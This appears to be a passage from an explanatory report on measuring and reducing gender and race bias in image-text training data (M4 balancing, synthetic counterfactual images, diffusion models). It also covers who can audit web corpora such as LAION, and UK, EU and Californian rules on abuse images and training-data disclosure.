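$$\mathrm{AB}_{\text{data}}=\max_{k,r}\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\bigr|$$

For a model, the probabilities $f_k(x)$ and $f_r(x)$ that it gives to group $k$ and label $r$ for a picture $x$ take the place of the counts:

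$$\mathrm{RB}_{\text{model}}=\max_k\,\bigl|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)]\bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{AB}_{\text{model}}=\max_{k,r}\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[f_r(x)\mid s_k=0]\bigr|$$

A hypothetical corpus of 1,000 pictures shows why a developer has to treat the two biases separately. It contains 600 men and 400 women, and the target is an even split. Each cell in the table gives the number of men, then the number of women.

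| | Original | A third of the men dropped at random | Balanced within each occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 90 / 20 | 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Nurses | 30 / 60 | 20 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| Everyone else | 480 / 320 | 320 / 320 | 320 / 320 |
| Total | 600 / 400 | 400 / 400 | 370 / 370 |
| Representation bias | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Association bias | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |

In the original dataset, 15% of the men and 5% of the women are doctors, while 5% of the men and 15% of the women are nurses. Dropping men at random equalises the totals but leaves those percentages roughly unchanged. Balancing within each occupation removes both biases but requires removing 260 pictures, including 70 of the 90 male doctors.

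### Multi-Modal Moment Matching

In a web corpus, groups and labels overlap, so a developer can't simply cut every combination down to the size of the smallest. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, developed a method called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4) for this case. It gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping the pair. The weights have to satisfy two constraints, within small tolerances $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$:

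$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\bigr|\le\epsilon_R\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\bigr|\le\epsilon_D$$

The first constraint brings each group's weighted share to its target. The second does the same among the pairs with a given label. In the invented corpus, a weight of 20/90 for male doctors and 1 for female doctors would leave about 20 of each.

Many sets of weights can satisfy these constraints. M4 looks for the weights that stay closest to a common rate $\eta$, the share of the corpus that the developer wants to keep. It minimises

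$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u\,(q-\eta)^2\bigr]+V\cdot(\text{total violation of the constraints})$$

while holding the average weight at $\eta$. The developer can use $u$ to protect pairs of high quality, and $V$ sets how heavily a violation counts. The solution for each pair is

$$q=\min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \eta-\frac{v\cdot a+\mu}{u}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

The list $a$ records how the pair contributes to each bias, $v$ holds a penalty for each bias, and $\mu$ keeps the average weight at $\eta$. The program learns the penalties by processing the pairs one at a time. If it has kept too many pairs with male doctors, the penalty for that combination rises and the next such pair gets a lower weight. The researchers' bound on the number of pairs required depends on the number of groups and labels, not on the size of the corpus, so the method is practical for billions of pairs.

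M4 needs labels for gender and occupation. An image classifier supplies one set from the picture, and a word search supplies another from the caption. The two sets often differ. For example, the caption "archery bow and arrow aim" doesn't mention gender, but the classifier detects a woman in the picture. Merging the sets, so that a label counts as present if either contains it, can hide a bias. The researchers show this with eight constructed image-caption pairs in which the merged labels for gender and occupation are uncorrelated, although the separate ones have correlations above 0.5. M4 therefore keeps the sets separate and removes the correlations between gender and occupation labels both within and across them.

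The researchers set $\eta$ to 90%, the highest rate at which the constraints could still hold. The invented corpus, in which every picture shows a person, lost 26% of its pictures. A real corpus loses less, probably because many pictures on the web show nobody.

### What balancing did to CLIP

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, three for each setup, mostly on 1 billion English pairs from WebLI. They compared the original data with two balanced versions. One removed the correlation between gender and occupation. The other also removed the correlation between gender and 42 proxies, which are related concepts that a language model suggested, such as "briefcase", "helmet" and "machine". After the first kind of balancing, a model might still link pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the corpus.

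They measured representation bias on 8,000 ImageNet pictures as the difference between the average probabilities of "man" and "woman". Most of these pictures are unrelated to people, so an unbiased model should favour neither word. For association bias, they compared how strongly each model linked the names of occupations with pictures of men and with pictures of women. These pictures came from two face datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, and from MIAP, which shows people in everyday scenes.

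Balancing lowered both biases. More training on the original data didn't reduce representation bias and made association bias worse. Wang and colleagues later confirmed the first result with up to 100 billion pairs. Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with larger representations and more training, but reversed some of the improvement in association bias. This is probably because the extra constraints compete with the original ones when M4 can't satisfy them all. The researchers also note that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can increase a model's dependence on gender.

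The timing of the balanced data affected representation bias but had little effect on association bias. In some runs, the researchers switched between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of the training. Representation bias depended on which data came last, so a final 10% on balanced data largely fixed it. Association bias depended on the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of order, so a final 10% did little. The researchers therefore recommend using balanced data from the start. Their result also suggests that further training a balanced model on ordinary web data could quickly bring the representation bias back.

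A model could score well on both measures by losing the ability to tell men from women. Tests on the three picture sets showed no significant difference in this ability between models trained on the balanced data and those trained on the original data.

Balancing improved classification on average but made retrieval worse. M4 had removed many pictures of people, and an object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. Few ImageNet labels concern people, so a model tested on ImageNet benefits from training on more pictures of other things. About 40% of the pictures in COCO, one of the two retrieval tests, have captions that mention people. To check this explanation, the researchers dropped pairs with people at random, without balancing the data, and saw the same rise in classification and fall in retrieval. They also tried keeping these pairs and replacing words such as "she"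 and "gentlemen" with neutral ones. This changed quality very little, but they left further study of the method, including its effect on bias, for later work.

### How much bias remains

The researchers then trained a stronger type of model, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples from a quality-filtered part of WebLI, once with balancing (including the proxies) and once without. SigLIP resembles CLIP but classifies each image-text combination separately as a match or a mismatch. To test for bias, they gave each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which showed a person in a given occupation, such as a nurse. The gap is the difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points.

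| Picture set | Without balancing | With balancing | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 77% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 88% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 72% |

This time quality didn't suffer. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO pictures with the right caption ranked in the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. All the other reported scores also rose slightly. The researchers attribute the gains to the better data and architecture, but the comparison seems to rest on one training run each, so such small gains could be due to chance.

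A gap of 29.9 points means the model still picks one gender about 65% of the time for the worst occupation, down from 69%. M4 had removed most of the measured correlation from the data, yet at least 72% of the model's largest gap remained on every picture set. Some of the remaining gap may come from mistakes in the labels, and some from things M4 had no labels for. The proxies may also have increased it, since they worsened association bias in the earlier experiments, but the researchers didn't train a SigLIP model without them to test this.

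Balancing also fell short in a much simpler setting, where label errors were not the problem. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues predicted people's income level from census records that state each person's sex. M4 reduced the gap between men and women in the predictions from 18.6 points to 9.1. Methods that change the training objective or adjust the finished model's output reduced it to about 1 point, with somewhat more errors. The researchers conclude that developers should combine balancing with such methods.

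By the measures used in these experiments, simple balancing passes the test for displacement, because representation bias and association bias both fell. Adding proxies shifts some bias from representation to association. However, the test requires measuring several groups, and the experiments measured only perceived gender. M4 can handle any number of overlapping groups, but nobody checked whether dropping pairs made Black women, for instance, a smaller share of the women in the data.

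Google DeepMind has since used M4 in a released family of models. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) applied it to training data drawn 90% from English web pages and 10% from non-English ones, and trained on 40 billion examples. They report better fairness than the first SigLIP, but SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and more languages, so the improvement can't be credited to balancing alone. The two smallest models finish training on 4 billion examples that another model helps to select. Representation bias strongly follows the last data a model is trained on, so this stage could matter as much as the balancing before it.

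### Painting a different person into the same scene

Subsampling discards far more pictures when balancing race than when balancing gender. If the smallest of seven groups made up 3% of the people with a race label, equal shares would leave only 21% of those pictures. Other target shares would discard fewer, but subsampling can never add a picture of a rare group. It also balances only what has a label. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can still recognise men by combinations such as a dog, a pizza and a couch, even if each object appears equally often with women. The model can also use the colours in a picture or the distance between a person and an object, which hardly anyone labels.

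An alternative is to generate counterfactual images, which show a different person in the same scene. If every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman, no background feature, labeled or not, can predict gender.

Hirota and colleagues started with 28,487 COCO pictures whose captions state a gender. They masked the person and had an image generator paint a new one from the caption, using "man" or "woman" as needed. Generated images can also be stereotyped, for example by showing women in brighter clothes, so the researchers made 30 images for each gender and kept the one that best matched the caption and the original objects and colours. They then fine-tuned existing models on several versions of the data, five times each, and tested them on real pictures.

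The table shows results for ResNet-50, which lists the objects in a picture, and ClipCap, which writes captions. To compute the ratio, the researchers hid the people in the test pictures and compared how often the model predicted each gender. A ratio of 1 means the scene doesn't bias the prediction toward either gender. Leakage measures how much better a classifier can guess a person's gender from the model's list of objects than from the correct list. LIC, the score used earlier for richer captions, measures the same thing for the wording of captions.

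| Training pictures | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ratio | ResNet-50 leakage | ClipCap ratio | ClipCap LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra copies of rare combinations | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Fewer copies of common ones | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Real and synthetic | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Synthetic only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

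Dropping common combinations made ClipCap predict gender from the scene less often, but it made the captions more stereotyped. It also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by eight points. Training on synthetic pictures alone improved every bias score and barely reduced accuracy, and the results for skin tone were reportedly similar.

The mixture of real and synthetic pictures did worse than synthetic pictures alone because the models learned to recognise traces of the image generator. The mixture pairs each real picture with a synthetic one of the other gender. COCO has more men than women, so most of the synthetic pictures show women. The test pictures have 2.3 men for every woman. With the same proportions in training, 70% of the synthetic people would be women and 70% of the real people would be men, so traces of the generator would become a clue that the person is a woman.

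Hirota and colleagues confirmed this by repainting a random body part, such as a hand, in each test picture, which doesn't change anyone's gender. ClipCap trained on the mixture predicted 2.5 men for every woman on the untouched pictures, but 0.8 on the repainted ones. For the model trained only on synthetic pictures, the ratio barely changed (from 1.7 to 1.6), because every picture it had seen contained the same traces.

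Changing one attribute can accidentally alter another. Human raters compared 300 original pictures with the selected synthetic ones and chose the same skin-tone class for both people in only 29% of cases. The scale has ten classes, so many of the mismatches may be small. But the researchers don't report whether the new people tended to be lighter or darker, and a consistent shift would replace a gender imbalance with one in skin tone.

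### Fine-tuning CLIP on synthetic people

Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP entirely on synthetic images. A language model wrote about 8,300 captions for some 270 professions, such as "A chef garnishing a dish in a professional kitchen setup", with no mention of gender or race. An image generator made three pictures for each caption. The researchers then masked the hair, face, arms and legs and had another generator repaint them four times, varying nationality, age, gender, skin colour and body type. This gave about 100,000 pictures. During fine-tuning, an extra training objective pulled pictures of the same scene together, so that the model should recognise a doctor by the coat and the clinic. The researchers then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model forget other things it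 had learned.

They searched two sets of real pictures for professions and measured how far the results departed from equal treatment. MaxSkew, which the *FairDeDup* tests also used, is the logarithmic score for the most overrepresented group. NDKL compares the mix of groups with the target throughout the ranking and gives more weight to the top. For both, 0 means no skew. The table gives the scores for one version of CLIP before and after.

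| Measure | FairFace (faces only) | PATA (people in scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew, race | 0.41 → 0.25 | 0.46 → 0.39 |
| MaxSkew, gender | 0.26 → 0.13 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| NDKL, race | 0.17 → 0.10 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| NDKL, gender | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.18 |

On FairFace, the most favoured race fell from about 51% above its share to about 28% above. The improvement was much smaller on PATA, whose pictures are closer to what people really search, and the racial skew there didn't change when measured by NDKL. A second version of CLIP, about the same size but processing pictures in larger patches, gave similar results, except that its MaxSkew for gender on PATA stayed at 0.19.

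When the researchers tested retrieval on PATA with descriptions of the scenes, the score rose for all ten combinations of gender and race, and the gap between the best and worst fell from 8 points to 6. But the model's general ability declined, with accuracy on ImageNet falling from 68% to 61%. Giving the fine-tuned model a weight of 20% or less in the average avoided this loss but also reduced bias less.

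In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) repainted only people's visible skin, mainly faces and hands, so that the generator could not add stereotyped clothes. They made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 pictures of people in Conceptual Captions, and changed words such as "actress" in the captions to match.

They first used these pictures to train CLIP models from scratch, replacing none, half or all of the real pictures of people with the synthetic pairs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly as the synthetic share grew, but this may be because the corpus also grew, since two synthetic pictures replaced each real one. They didn't report how biased these models were.

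To study bias, they fine-tuned a CLIP model already trained on LAION-2B-en. One measure was how often the model chose the caption "a photo of a person" over "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". The original model chose "person" for 73% of men but only 5% of women, as if men were the default. The table shows this measure, the share of men and women whose gender the model recognised, and accuracy on ImageNet, all in percent.

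| Fine-tuning pictures | "Person" chosen for men / women | Gender recognised, men / women | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 / 5 | 98.6 / 98.4 | 70.2 |
| Real men and women | 39 / 9 | 98.9 / 97.4 | 70.0 |
| Real men, and women painted over men | 99 / 98 | 96.9 / 96.8 | 69.2 |
| Real women, and men painted over women | 100 / 85 | 81.1 / 100 | 69.1 |
| Only synthetic people, all with gender swapped | 98 / 73 | 29.5 / 98.3 | 67.7 |
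| All real and synthetic pictures | 3 / 7 | 97.1 / 91.2 | 63.3 |

Adding images with women painted over men gave the best result, with both measures almost equal for the two genders. But this was one of ten mixtures tried, so its lead may be partly due to luck.

Training only on images of people with swapped genders nearly removed the gender gaps in recognising doctors, nurses and patients, but the model now mistook about 70% of men for women. An audit that tested only those three categories would have missed this error. The men in the training images had male faces painted onto women's bodies, with the women's clothes and often their hair. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that CLIP recognises gender mainly by clothing and context. If so, the model had learned to associate "man" with women's clothes and no longer recognised ordinary men.

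So far, the evidence that synthetic counterfactuals reduce bias comes from fine-tuning, while the evidence for M4 comes mostly from pretraining. The results on timing give a reason to expect counterfactuals to reduce bias more in pretraining, at least for association bias. But adding synthetic women to a web corpus would create the kind of mixture from which Hirota's models learned to recognise the painting.

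*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test set for race and gender that changes only the faces in real photographs, because fully synthetic test pictures may contain generator artefacts that affect a model's answers. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested synthetic pictures as examples in the prompts of captioning models, without any training. Replacing real example pictures with synthetic ones reduced the gender gap among captions that stated a gender, but most models then stated a gender less often. Part of the improvement could therefore come from models leaving out gender for pictures they would have got wrong.

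### Balanced data and image generators

Balancing has worked less well for models that generate images. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) trained a diffusion model on FairFace faces with equal shares by race, age and gender. The model took no text prompts, so captions could not have skewed its output. It still generated a larger share of men than its training data contained, and balancing made little difference overall.

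The text encoder that processes prompts can be another source of bias. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses and philosophers, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and processed the prompts with text representations that were already biased. The prompt "person" gave a balanced result, but the model drew more female than male nurses and more male than female philosophers. The pictures were only 64 pixels wide and sometimes showed no person, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the training pictures can't explain the skew, which suggests that a developer who balances the pictures and keeps an existing text encoder will keep some of its stereotypes.

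Given the mismatch between captions and prompts described in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" would balance the corpus but might barely change what the model generates for "engineer". M4 offers some protection because it balances the words in captions as well as the people in pictures. If "male" and "female" are equally common beside "engineer", and men and women are equally common in those pictures, then the pictures whose captions state no gender must also be balanced, as long as the captions are accurate. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test any image generators.

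Reweighting the training of an existing generator can work with very little data. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024), Stable Diffusion produced only women for the prompt "nurse". After the model was fine-tuned with about 50 reference pictures and a training objective that corrects for the skew, it also produced a male nurse. The demonstration used one prompt and included no count of how often men appeared, so it provides little evidence about other professions or about race.

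*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, finds that changing the prompt, for example by adding gender words at random, is by far the most common way to make generated images more balanced. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) gives a reason why most people don't change the data instead: balancing data or fine-tuning requires access to the training data or the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models, and often a lot of computation.

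## Who can inspect a corpus before training

Auditing a corpus also requires access to the data, so nearly all published audits cover open corpora. Girrbach and colleagues list earlier corpus audits, all of which cover LAION's datasets or CommonPool.

Outsiders can't audit a corpus until its makers publish it, and from that day anyone can train on it. LAION announced LAION-400M on 20 August 2021, and Birhane and colleagues were unusually fast, searching a version from 12 September. Thiel began searching LAION-5B about a year after the release of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on it. The full count of people in LAION-400M didn't appear until 2025. A late audit can help explain a model's behaviour and warn the next developer, but it can't change what existing models were trained on.

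### What developers say about their own data

Developers can check a private corpus before training. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they scan training data for abuse images, but they publish much less about how their data portrays people. As an exception, OpenAI reported in 2022 how much DALL·E 2's filters had reduced the frequency of the words "woman" and "man" in captions. Google researchers have said that they balanced the training data for SigLIP 2, but outsiders can't check who is in it.

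Birhane and colleagues complain that Google's papers on ALIGN and on two image generators, Imagen and Parti, leave out critical details about the training data. They encourage companies to audit themselves, but consider self-audits less credible than independent ones. A company can choose what to report. OpenAI, for example, left out how many women appeared in the filtered model's images.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their training data secret. Elon Musk's AI company xAI argues that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Publishing a corpus could also invite copyright lawsuits, because photographers and artists could find their own work in it.

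### Storage, dead links and restricted labels

Even when a corpus is open, checking it takes more money and effort than collecting it. Birhane and colleagues noticed a very large number of screenshots in LAION's data but lacked the resources to measure what share of the data they made up.

The 6.2-terabyte figure for LAION-2B-en understates the storage needed to inspect its pictures. It comes to about 2.7 kilobytes per image-text pair, but LAION had discarded image files under five kilobytes, so the figure can't include the pictures at their original size. It probably covers the texts, links and other metadata. Even if every picture were only five kilobytes, the pictures would take up another 11.6 terabytes, and most web pictures are much larger.

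Birhane and colleagues cite research showing that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, or 700 million pairs, are duplicates. An auditor could save work by labelling each duplicated pair once, but would still have to count every copy in the totals, because a model trained on the full corpus learns from all of them.

The links in a corpus also stop working. Girrbach and colleagues could not download 9.3% of the images in LAION-400M about 13 months after its announcement. If links kept failing at that rate, about 62% of the images would still be available at the end of 2026. This projection is rough because some downloads fail for other reasons, such as websites blocking automated requests.

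Links to illegal pictures probably fail even faster. LAION estimates that about 1,228 (55%) of the 2,236 suspected links it deleted were already dead, assuming that all the live ones were among the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

A working link may also lead to a different picture, for example if someone has bought an expired web address. Anyone who downloads the corpus can check for a replacement by comparing the picture's hash with the one LAION holds, but a mismatch may only mean that a website has resized the picture.

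Auditors could avoid most of the labelling work by reusing existing labels, but Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels only on request. Anyone who wants to check the study's results against those labels therefore needs the researchers' permission.

### Who may handle abuse images

Someone who downloads a web corpus to audit it may end up possessing illegal pictures. Stanford and LAION reduced this risk by comparing hashes and leaving any viewing to organisations permitted to do it. LAION recommends that everyone who builds a corpus from the web do the same, but it had to arrange access to the hash lists with each organisation separately. It suggests a shared service to give researchers access to such lists.

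British law lets few people handle child sexual abuse images. It bans making and possessing them, including AI-generated ones. The Protection of Children Act 1978 provides defences for people who investigate crime and for the intelligence agencies, and the Online Safety Act 2023 added one for Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Internet Watch Foundation is one of the few organisations with a licence to search for abuse images online, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025).

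These restrictions also made it risky for developers to test their own models. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, says the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce abuse images or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers create a defence for authorised testers. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can use the defence until ministers make regulations, Parliament approves them and the government authorises the tester. As of early December 2026, ministers do not seem to have made these regulations.

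The UK government plans to authorise only a small number of organisations, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is helping to design the conditions of authorisation, which should prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Candidates include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The government can charge testers fees, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions.

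The new defence probably won't help someone who audits a corpus before training. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives the example of possessing a model optimised to produce abuse images. The definition also covers activities "in connection with" such a test, so an authorised tester might argue that it includes examining a model's training data. This argument would be much harder to make if nobody had trained a model on the corpus yet.

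Testing the model can't replace searching the corpus. A model that produces an abuse image may not have learned from one. Friedrich and colleagues trained image generators on strictly filtered data, and the generators still produced some unsafe pictures. AISI and Thorn's safety protocol lists reliable detection of abuse images in training data as an unsolved technical problem.

### What the EU and California require

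The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) covers that model and its later releases. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not require this summary to report how the data portrays social groups. It separately requires technical documentation for regulators, which should describe methods used to detect bias in the data where applicable, but developers don't have to publish it.

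California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 if people in California can use them, even for free. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 items for the summary. They include the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. The developer must also say whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why.

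Neither law requires a developer to measure how its training data portrays social groups and publish the result. California's requirement to disclose data cleaning comes closest. If OpenAI released DALL·E 2 today, it would have to disclose that it had filtered out sexual and violent images, but not that the filters had removed captions with "woman" at more than twice the rate of captions with "man".

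The first training data summaries under California's law were vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists the company's data sources as public data, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic do not give details about particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other developers to model their summaries on these two.

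xAI wants the courts to block the Californian law. It argues that the law forces it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and help people work out where a system's biases might come from, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of more transparency, which it describes in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

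California's argument about bias is weak when summaries are as general as OpenAI's. Al Sahili and colleagues found very different gender skews in CLIP models trained on OpenAI's and LAION's data, yet both corpora would fit the description "publicly available data". To predict such a difference, a reader would need to know at least each group's share of the data and the words that accompany each group, and the law doesn't require disclosure of either.

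A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

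### Arguments for and against open corpora

LAION argues that openness is the safest policy because anyone can inspect a dataset and help correct it. The history of LAION-5B partly supports this. Outsiders found abuse images in the dataset, which they could not have done in a private corpus, and LAION then withdrew and cleaned it. Open data also lets researchers repeat a training run with one change to the data.

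But openness also helped spread the harmful material. From its release in 2022 until December 2023, anyone could download a list that included the addresses of abuse images. Human Rights Watch later gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed this for only some of them, but removed every link that matched.

Personal data is a problem for adults too. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found sensitive personal information in CommonPool. They also mention researchers who detected 50 million faces in LAION-400M, mainly to train a model that analyses faces. The people in those pictures probably didn't agree to this. Keeping a corpus private stops outsiders from misusing it in this way, though the company that holds it still can.

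LAION now asks people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This may discourage casual misuse, though it can't stop someone from passing on a copy.

Independent auditors could also inspect private data on the developer's computers before training and publish only totals, such as each group's share before and after a filter. The links and any trade secrets would stay with the company. Birhane and colleagues want regulators and funders to help provide computing resources for independent auditors, which would make such inspections more practical. But the EU and Californian disclosure rules don't provide for these inspections, and the auditors would still have to trust the developer to show them the whole corpus.
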